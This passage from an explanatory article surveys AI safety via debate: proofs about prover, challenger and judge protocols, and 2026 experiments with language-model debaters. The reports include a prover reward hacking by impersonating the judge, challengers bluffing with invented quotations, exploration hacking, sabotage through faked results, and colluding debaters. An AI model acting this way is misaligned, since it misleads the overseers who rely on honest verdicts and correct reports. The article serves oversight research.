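Li and colleagues also proved that a cleverer choice of steps can't solve the problem of checking the long, fragile argument. Suppose a checker can see all 1,000 steps but can learn whether a step is true only by asking for a human judgement on it. If it asks about 20 steps, there is always some false version of the argument that it accepts at most two percentage points less often than the true one. The proof treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. A doctor who knows that comparisons between groups of patients often go wrong would check those steps first, and might achieve a much larger difference between the two acceptance rates, unless the prover had expected this and put the flaw elsewhere.

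Robustness also depends on the pieces of evidence being independent. If all 66 papers rely on the same faulty database, checking a few of them against each other won't reveal the fault. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. Many arguments also can't be made robust. A mathematical proof, for example, usually fails if any step fails. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust enough.

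### When only the model's version is short

An argument that is short for the model may be very long for a person. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert uses concepts the layperson lacks, and may trust them because of long experience rather than explicit proof.

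Barnes gave Filan the example of a physicist who has learned from many problems that reasoning about energy usually works better than reasoning about forces. A debater could again use bisection to defend this, claiming that the approach did well on each half of those problems and inviting the opponent to dispute one half. But neither debater remembers how the approach did on each problem, so neither knows which half to dispute. A model that has learned a rule of thumb from its training data is in the same position.

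An argument written for a person to follow can be far longer than the model's own version. If a model reaches a conclusion in 100 steps, and each step takes 1,000 simpler ones to justify to a person, the human version has 100,000 steps. A challenger as capable as the prover may easily find any error in the 100 steps, but the judge can't follow them. The challenger may be no better than anyone else at finding the error in the 100,000 steps that the judge can follow.

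Barnes and Christiano had hoped debate would avoid this problem. Earlier proofs showed that a judge could settle questions whose full arguments were exponentially long by checking only a small part, but these proofs assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano now think that with realistic debaters, we can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters have the resources to verify in full. Having both sides write out their whole argument in terms the judge understands works only when that version is short enough to write.

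Sometimes the human version follows the model's own concepts closely enough that the model would detect a false step. Its failure to find one is then evidence that the argument is sound, but the judge can't tell when this is so. In her 2025 comment, Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise such cases. It would accept the long proof that the primality test works, because debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a lemma is right. It would reject the argument about the factors of RSA-2048 because debaters can't quickly check its lemmas.

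## What can a debate between two models guarantee?

Under optimistic verification, a false report stands if nobody checks it. In a debate, a second model, the challenger, always argues against the first, and training rewards it for winning. The challenger gets this training whether or not errors are common, so the verifier's dilemma disappears. Debate takes more work than optimistic verification, because every claim, even a true one, requires two models and some of a judge's time.

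Rewarding the winner helps only if the honest side tends to win. Theorists have therefore looked for rules under which they can prove that an honest debater has a winning strategy. Their proofs also show how much the debaters must be able to do, and obfuscated arguments have made this requirement the hardest part of the problem.

### A judge with little time

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two models take turns making short statements about a question, and that a person then decide which gave the most true and useful information. In a small test with handwritten digits, a judge program that saw only six pixels of each image was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time with one.

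The main argument in "AI safety via debate" comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose the judge has only *polynomial time*, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working from one model's answer, such a judge can confirm claims that have a short proof, which are the problems in *NP*. For instance, the factors 89 and 97 prove that 8,633 is composite. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

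A second debater can make a claim easier to judge. Suppose a model claims that White can force a win in a board game within 100 moves. There may be no short proof, because White needs a reply to everything Black might do. But two perfect players can play the game out, with the prover as White and the challenger as Black, and the judge only has to see who won. If the claim is true, the prover wins whatever the challenger tries.

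The general proof uses bisection. A computation with little memory can still run for a huge number of steps, say $2^{100}$. The prover states what the memory holds halfway through, and the challenger says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 100 rounds the judge checks the one remaining step. On a rollup, both parties have run the computation and can compare records. Nobody could run $2^{100}$ steps, but the challenger still has to know which half is wrong, so the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

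With debaters that powerful, the judge needs to read very little. In the protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which resembles a naysayer proof, the prover writes down the value of every gate in a circuit and the challenger gives the number of a wrong one. The judge reads that number and the values of the gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. The paper proves that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

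When the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, a debate needs at least 20 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 are enough however complex the problem, but their bound is 43 if the circuit that carries out the judge's check has a trillion gates. That is still very few, though each query only reads a bit, which is much easier than deciding whether two groups of patients are similar enough to compare.

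### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for unlimited computing power. They treated human judgement as an oracle and, in the simplest version, assumed that it always gives the same answer to the same question. The rules are short:

1. The prover writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge.
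2. The challenger goes through the argument and either accepts it or names one step as wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and whatever it relies on. If the step is wrong, the challenger wins; otherwise, the prover wins.

An honest challenger can always defeat a false argument by checking every step, which takes about as much work as producing the argument. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

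Under these rules, the challenger searches the whole argument for a hidden flaw so that the judge doesn't have to. In the medical report, the challenger examines all 1,000 steps instead of 20. A model might do this in minutes, while a doctor would need 167 hours. The doctor then spends ten minutes checking the step the model names.

That search requires the challenger to predict how a person would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much of models. The prover must also be able to write out the whole argument for a person, so the protocol doesn't help when the written argument would be far too long or when the model relies on a rule of thumb.

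After training, no human takes part. Users trust the prover's answer unless the challenger points out a flaw, so this is a form of optimistic verification. Unlike in a rollup, the designers train a challenger for the job and run it on every claim.

People often disagree about a step, so the protocol has a second version that uses probabilities. In one example, the prover reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the challenger objects, raters vote on the study. The prover wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

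How close it must be depends on a number $K$, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in such shares. If no share changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of reaching the conclusion changes by less than $K$ points. The number of votes grows as $K^2$, so the method saves effort only if $K$ is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for 1,000 steps. If all 1,000 steps must hold, $K$ can be close to 1,000, and the method no longer saves effort.

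The published constants are also very large. Even with $K = 1$, the share has to match the prediction to within about 0.17 percentage points, and the judge collects about 20 million votes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues only needed constants that made the proof work, and a practical version could surely use smaller ones. Still, the number of human judgements can be far too large even if it doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

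### Putting odds on each part

Earlier protocols avoided writing everything out by having the prover split a claim into parts and the challenger choose one to dispute. A prover could then win by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed who makes the choice in *prover-estimator debate*. Each round goes as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into smaller claims.
2. The challenger, called the estimator, gives the probability of each possible combination of true and false answers to them.
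3. The prover picks a smaller claim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The next round is about that claim. In the last round, a person judges it.

The prover earns a larger reward the further off the estimate is, provided it correctly identified whether the estimate was too high or too low. It can also earn a reward when the estimator's probabilities for the parts of a claim don't fit its probability for the whole.

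Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false conclusion with 1,000 claims, exactly one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can report that one claim is false and give each a 99.9% chance of being true, without having to find the false one. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing.

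Now suppose that all 1,000 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest estimator can give the same answer as before. It is now completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 percentage points off on each part, so the honest prover has almost no error to expose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition called *stability*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For the 1,000 claims, $\rho$ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certainly false.

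Only an honest prover needs a stable argument. For every dishonest prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore stays sound without stability, but it may reject true claims.

An honest prover may earn only slightly more than a dishonest one. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round so that an estimator can't profit by lying early and correcting itself later. If the last round is worth 1, an honest prover is guaranteed an average of $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate with $d$ levels. For $\rho$ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. A prover that answers correctly only 90% of the time earns at most nine-tenths of this, plus a small allowance for the estimator's imperfections, so training would have to detect a difference of about 0.0004.

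The proof also allows the estimator to be very large. Its size grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 512 for three parts and more than $10^{89}$ for 99, so the prover has to split each claim into only a few parts.

Even a small estimator may be hard to find. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting errors the prover could exploit, but this procedure needs the true answers, so it can't be run in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the exponential running time as probably necessary, and lists finding natural assumptions that would allow a faster method as an open problem.

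The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers who joined the project found the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses each part's overall probability instead.

### Objecting that an argument is fragile

Li, Xun and Chen then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In the version by Li and colleagues, the prover splits a claim into parts and says whether each is true. The challenger can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, and if it is, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a part at random and the debate moves to that part. A person judges the last part reached.

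In the earlier example of the published papers, a prover who falsely says that two-thirds of them support the claim has miscounted at least one-sixth of all the papers. The challenger samples only from the two-thirds, so the chance of catching the lie is at least

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If the prover counts only 50 papers out of 99, the chance can be as low as 1 in 50.

*Fractional block sensitivity*, also written $\rho$, is the reciprocal of this chance: 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. It measures the same thing as the stability condition. To calculate it for any argument, the challenger gives each part $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$, so that every set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total that achieves this is $\rho$:

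$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i, \quad\text{where}\quad \sum_{i \in S} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every set } S \text{ that overturns the conclusion.}$$

With 66 supporting papers out of 99, overturning the majority takes 17 errors. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The challenger picks parts in proportion to their weights and finds an error with probability at least $1/\rho$.

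The weights also work for arguments in which some premises matter more than others. Suppose the conclusion also depends on the premise that the search for papers missed nothing important. That premise gets a weight of 1, which raises $\rho$ to about 4.9, and the challenger examines it about one time in five. An argument can therefore depend on a few critical premises without being too fragile, but not on hundreds.

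The challenger has to understand how the parts of an argument support its conclusion, but doesn't need to know which part is false. A prover who hides one flaw among 1,000 necessary steps loses because anyone can see that the argument is fragile.

The savings multiply when the parts have parts of their own. With 99 parts per claim and three levels, there are $99^3$ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If $\rho$ is 4 at every level, one debate about a false claim reaches a false statement at the bottom with probability at least $1/4^3$, or 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 293 times raises the chance of catching the false claim to 99%. At ten minutes per judgement, those debates take about 49 hours to judge, while checking every claim at the bottom would take about 162,000 hours.

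By the earlier formula for deterrence, a prover that faces only one such debate needs a bond of 63 times the gain from lying. With 293 debates, a bond of about 1% of the gain is enough.

No protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. The limit that Li and colleagues proved for 20 questions about 1,000 steps holds more generally. If a checker asks $m$ questions, its probability of accepting a true argument is at most $m/\rho^d$ higher than its probability of accepting some false version of that argument. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least $0.8\rho^d$ questions, which is 52 in this example. However the checker chooses its questions, there is some set of statements that it will rarely ask about and that is large enough for errors there to overturn the conclusion. If the errors are in that set, the checker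 can't tell the false argument from the true one unless it happens to ask about the set.

This limit also includes the answers the challenger predicts for itself. With doubly-efficient debate, a person would need to make only one judgement here, but the challenger would have to predict the answers to all 970,299 questions.

| Protocol | What the challenger does | Cost in the example with 99 parts and three levels | Main restriction |
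|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Identifies the false part at each level | One final check | The debaters need unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Checks every step | One human judgement and up to 970,299 predictions of human judgements | The prover must write out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimates probabilities for the parts | An estimator whose size includes a factor above $10^{89}$ | The argument must be stable and each split small |
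| Li and colleagues' protocol | Tests for fragility, then samples | 293 debates for a 99% chance of catching a lie | The argument must not be fragile |

Li and colleagues' guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. In prover-estimator debate, some estimator can do well against any given dishonest prover, but the right estimator depends on the prover, just as the winning move in rock-paper-scissors depends on the opponent's move. The estimator would have to adapt each time training changed the prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each prover update. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other side does, so the challenger can follow the same sampling rule against every prover.

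The older guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. A prover could be right on 99% of them and lie about the most valuable drug. The new guarantee applies to each question separately, so a prover can't lower its chance of getting caught by choosing which question to lie about.

### What the proofs take for granted

These results describe debaters who follow good strategies and a judge who gives the right answers. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute worked out what else a developer would have to show. They imagined an AI agent that does AI research in an isolated datacentre, where it works for perhaps 12 hours, hands over a paper and is then reset. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. To argue that the agent is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

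1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Errors stay rare once the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. A few errors can't cause a disaster.

Theorems about debate mainly support the second claim, and only if people judge the final statements correctly. The researchers expect random mistakes to average out over a long training run, but worry more about systematic ones, such as shared biases that a debater could learn to exploit. The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open problem whether the estimator could block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

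When the aim is to check a single report, even random mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true statements and the prover has to survive all 293 debates, an honest prover passes only about 5% of the time. Counting the failures would be better than requiring the prover to survive every debate. With a judge who wrongly rejects 1% of true statements and wrongly accepts 1% of false ones, an honest prover fails in about 1% of debates and a dishonest one in at least 2.5%. Telling the two apart with 99% confidence takes roughly 1,500 debates, or 250 hours of judging.

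Splitting an argument can also hide errors that no single part contains. The researchers point out that a prover could define a term differently in different parts, as happened with "works" in the medical report. Questioning separate copies of the prover can expose such shifts, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include that questioning. The researchers also warn about papers whose statements are all true but subtly misleading. A debate about whether the medical report contains a false statement could miss its 20 slanted decisions about which trials to include.

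The challenger has to be capable enough as well, and training has to bring out its abilities. The capability it needs depends on the protocol. Doubly-efficient debate needs a challenger that can judge every step, while the challenger in Li and colleagues' protocol only has to analyse the argument's structure. Either challenger might hold back through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, so that people don't learn about it. The developer would need evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards, and the researchers say that nobody yet knows how to get it.

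They conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. The argument also covers only settings where a few mistakes do little harm. A hospital about to change its treatment because of one report isn't in such a setting, and a low average error rate would give it limited reassurance.

### Whether debaters can learn to win

Training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They also question the emphasis on PSPACE, arguing that AI's advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned about the world than from being able to solve the hardest computational problems.

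In this setup, the debaters face a series of questions. For each, the prover proposes an answer, the two sides argue and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answers, and they have to learn from the verdicts what persuades the judge.

The result depends on how the designer measures the challenger's success. If the aim is to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case, all strategies are equally good for the challenger, including always giving in, because a prover with an unbeatable argument would win every debate. Lechner and colleagues constructed a small example in which such a challenger leaves the prover with a one in four chance of giving the wrong answer for ever. They suggest counting only the defeats the challenger could have avoided. In the same example, the prover then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

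Even with this better measure, opposition can hinder learning. In another example, opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, however long they continue, whereas debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge considers true make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest exploring training with cooperating debaters. Their examples are artificial, so they don't show how often opposition would fail. Cooperation is also risky, since a prover and challenger who don't care about the truth could work together to deceive the judge.

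An unreliable judge makes it harder to learn from either labelled examples or debate, but the damage can be many times greater in debate. With labelled examples, each wrong label leads to about one extra mistake in the long run. In debate, if the best possible debaters would make $D$ mistakes with a perfect judge, $k$ wrong verdicts can in some cases lead to a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times D$, even when the debaters cooperate. A judge who is wrong in 1% of debates could therefore train a model that is wrong much more often.

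## How well do model challengers and judges perform in tests?

Theorems about debate assume that the debaters play well and the judge rules correctly. In 2026, several groups measured how far real models and people meet these assumptions, mostly on mathematics and programming problems with known answers. Earlier results were mixed. Short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, but debates did help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain from training models to debate.

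### Answers that nobody refuted

Marro and colleagues tested their method, in which an answer counts as correct if no rival model proves it wrong, on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all, and the other seven models each attempted it, for a total of 2,464 answers. A question stayed in the test only if the answer from the model that wrote it survived objections from every other model. Each model had up to five tries per area to meet this condition. The four strongest models succeeded in every area, but GPT-3.5 succeeded in only 8, and 271 questions remained.

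The model that wrote each question then acted as challenger to the other models' answers. The two sides could argue for up to five turns each, and then the models not involved in the dispute voted. If the vote wasn't unanimous, a person decided. The challengers accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. The model judges unanimously upheld 566 of these objections, and only 44 disputes about answers went to people.

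People ruled on 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim, including preliminary trials and disputes about the questions themselves. They all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. The resulting ranking of the eight models roughly matched their scores in three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, so withstanding objections was related to being correct.

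Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn. The ranking barely changed, even with GPT-3.5 as the judge. This is limited evidence that models can replace human judges, because people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results in the ranking, and changing a few of those could hardly reorder eight models. In one published example, GPT-3.5 ruled for the prover although its written reasons supported the challenger.

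Marro and colleagues tested the challengers by comparing their verdicts with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which they used as a substitute for the truth. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each challenger's verdicts, while the models' share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. GPT-3.5 had the lowest share of correct answers, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its verdicts. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. That is probably true here, but the challengers had the advantage of checking answers to questions they had written and solved themselves. GPT-3.5's few surviving questions may also have been so easy that it could score well by approving almost every answer.

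Some false answers still went unrefuted. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question and found that 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.23%) were contradictory, so at least one answer in each of those 160 pairs must be false.

The share of false answers may differ from 4.23%. If seven models answer a question correctly and one gets it wrong, the error produces seven contradictory pairs, so the 160 pairs could come from as few as 23 false answers. However, the comparison misses any error that appears in all the surviving answers to a question.

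If only 23 false answers survived and the 566 upheld objections were all valid, the challengers caught about 96% of false answers. This estimate of the detection probability is generous, and it applies to honest mistakes, mostly by weak models. Contradictions appeared in 15% to 18% of pairs that included GPT-3.5, but in only 3 of 1,570 pairs among the four strongest models. GPT-5.4 judged 97% to 99% of those four models' answers correct, so the test included few errors by strong models and none by a model that was trying to hide an error.

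### Training a prover against a challenger

Training a model on a judge's verdicts can reward it for errors that the judge misses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a challenger could prevent this. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the judge. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the prover's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

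Without a challenger, the prover's accuracy rose for a while and then fell, although its reward kept rising. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward instead of doing the task well. The prover learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. It did so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

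In the debate version, the same model also learned to play the challenger. It wrote a short critique of each solution, and its reward was the share of verdicts against the prover. With the challenger, the judge remained much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the prover's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the prover's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
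|---|---|
| Judge without a challenger | 72.6% |
| Judge with a challenger | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The challenger closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge and training with correct answers. Peak accuracy rose by only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without correct answers to compare with, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

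The evidence comes from three runs without a challenger, four with one, and a single run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues admit that their statistics overstate how certain the result is, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The prover also learned more slowly in the debate version, where the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and spent half the training on the challenger. Slower learning might explain part of the delay in reward hacking, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

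The challenger was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But attacking solutions earned it more reward, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Some of its critiques identified steps that the prover had skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem.

With no length limit, the challenger wrote longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, report that the prover's accuracy then collapsed. They explain that the challenger has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already seen, whereas the prover has to write a solution that withstands any attack.

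The researchers prevented this by capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. They say the cap may also keep the challenger from properly explaining a subtle flaw. They expect that in debate training with current models, the players will end up exploiting the judge unless the designers restrict them in some way.

Another test used a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The challenger then relied mostly on bluffing, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the prover of misreading the problem. Letting the prover reply helped a good deal, and its accuracy nearly matched that of a prover trained with the stronger judge and no reply. The replies were not very instructive, and included capital letters and accusations against the challenger.

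In another test, the prover was told to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction too, and the prover went back to solving the problems. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be much harder to correct than one merely following an instruction.

Another experiment tested finding an error separately from demonstrating it. The challenger learned fairly well when training rewarded it for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when training rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for the challenger to learn from.

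Brown-Cohen and Kenton use the debate only for training, then discard the challenger and keep the prover's first answer. They accept that the challenger may lie, as long as the prover becomes more accurate and better aligned. Someone checking a single medical report needs a different kind of challenger, because if a challenger objects to nearly everything, the reader learns almost nothing from an objection until somebody has checked it.

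### A similar experiment in which the judge did worse

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. The prover again became more accurate, but the challenger learned to deceive the judge with spurious criticisms, so exploitation of the judge got worse.

Kenton and colleagues point to several differences in design between their study and that of Wells and colleagues, who used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and an easier set of problems. Before training, that model could already solve most of the problems and recognise correct solutions, so it had little left to learn. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, and adjusted all of its weights in training.

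The limit on critique length may matter at least as much. Kenton and colleagues' challenger also exploited the judge until they capped its critiques at 150 words. The two experiments therefore agree more than their main results suggest, since in both a challenger could win by persuasion.

A prover can improve while the judge gets worse, because reinforcement learning only needs right answers to receive more reward than wrong ones. Suppose spurious critiques reduce the judge's approval of right answers from 90% to 30%, and of wrong answers from 40% to 10%. Right answers still receive three times as much reward as wrong ones, so the prover can keep learning. But this judge would be useless for deciding whether to accept a particular report, because it would reject 70% of the correct ones.

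It also isn't clear whether the challenger needs to be part of training at all. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, using a challenger that did not learn alongside the prover was no better than having no challenger. Other work they cite found that optimising the challenger as well as the prover added little.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with language models and reinforcement learning, using questions about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but report that the incentives were still misaligned.

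### When a challenger helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested what a challenger adds without any training. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A stronger model was both prover and challenger, and a weaker one was the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the challenger couldn't help just by revealing hidden information. The challenger was allowed to agree with the prover.

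The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the prover argues for its answer and nobody replies. The measure was *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. A judge who always approves therefore scores badly, even if most answers are right.

They also reviewed the judges' written reasons to see how often a judge had worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict. The last two columns of the table give these rates.

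| Prover and challenger | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a challenger, in points | Judge verified, without challenger | Judge verified, with challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
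| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the challenger was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the challenger's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the challenger was no better than the judge. The judge often stopped checking once it had a critique to summarise, so having a challenger can make a judge check less.

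Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the two failed pairings. This gap didn't predict where the challenger would help, although it is often given as a reason to expect debate to work. Whether the challenger helped depended on the difference between the challenger and the judge.

In the successful pairings, judges endorsed false answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more true ones. Their scores were within 3 points of the challenger's.

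The whole gain came from the challenger's first message. Leaving out the later exchanges made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues found replies useful with their weakest judge, but their challenger, unlike those of Elasky and colleagues, had learned in training to bluff, which gave the prover something to rebut.

The size of the gain depended on the prompt. Simpler instructions improved the judge's performance without a challenger in the 122-billion-parameter Qwen pairing, and the gain from adding a challenger fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. On the programming problems, replacing the challenger with a second advocate for the prover's side didn't produce the same benefit, so the benefit came from opposition and not just extra computing.

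Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is still a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, and neither condition was met in the other two, so it is unclear which condition matters more. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they added mathematics problems and described the result in terms of a minimum capability that the judge must reach.

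### Do people judge debates better than models?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended the statement assigned to it, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

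Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the experiment where a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Opposing arguments therefore seem to have helped people notice that they were wrong. But guessing between the two options would give 50%, and even after the debate people were wrong about 42% of the time, which is poor for a judge who decides whether a medical report stands.

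After the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In these comparisons, the models were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate, although the title could suggest that people were the better judges. The models also had fewer mistakes to correct. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a debate can mislead a model that would have been right without it.

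Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related topic after the debate, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the data provide no statistical support for their claim that the benefit transferred.

Groups of human judges did better than single judges. A weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in any of the experiments. No form of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of groups of models, even as the groups grew. When similar judges discussed their verdicts, those in the minority who had been right switched to the wrong answer more often than those who had been wrong switched to the right one. This happened even when the correct minority was more confident. In more diverse groups, the effect was reversed.

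### Challengers for research mathematics

Competition problems have short answers that a researcher can look up. The systems in this part attempted research problems with no published solutions, and models checked long written proofs.

Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, entered their system in FirstProof, a challenge with ten such problems. A prover writes a proof, a challenger looks for gaps and errors, and the prover revises it. Both roles use the same model, GPT-5.5-Pro. The challenger remembers earlier versions of the proof so it can follow the revisions, but the system wipes its memory every three rounds. If the challenger approves a proof, a fresh copy with no memory of the discussion must also approve it.

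Expert referees judged six of the ten submissions correct, with minor revisions at most. One problem produced no submission because of technical errors, and a single query to GPT-5.5-Pro solved four of the other nine. The full system did better, but it cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for the single query, and the challenger was only one of several additions.

The challenger's failures are more informative than the overall score:

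- **A false proof got through.** On the eighth problem, the challenger approved a proof that relied on a technical claim which the cited papers didn't support. The referees rejected it.
- **A good proof didn't.** On the third problem, the challenger rejected every version, although the referees found the submitted proof correct apart from minor revisions.
- **Familiarity made the challenger lenient.** On the tenth problem, the challenger with a memory approved seven versions of an incomplete proof. The fresh copy rejected all seven, and the referees also found the proof incomplete.

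Schmitt and colleagues later gave the false proof back to GPT-5.5-Pro. The model partly identified the weak point but described it as fixable with minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it identified that a substantial part was missing. It did not conclude with high confidence that the central claim was unproved until it had read the referees' reports. If a challenger reports such a serious flaw as a small gap, people may still accept the proof.

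The fresh copy didn't protect against misunderstandings it shared with the prover. Researchers also gave the system open problems of their own, and two of the 21 outputs they reviewed solved an easier problem than the one they had asked about. Schmitt and colleagues note that a challenger that reads the question the same way as the prover is unlikely to catch this. The reviewers reported no mathematically false proofs, though many of the outputs didn't claim a complete solution.

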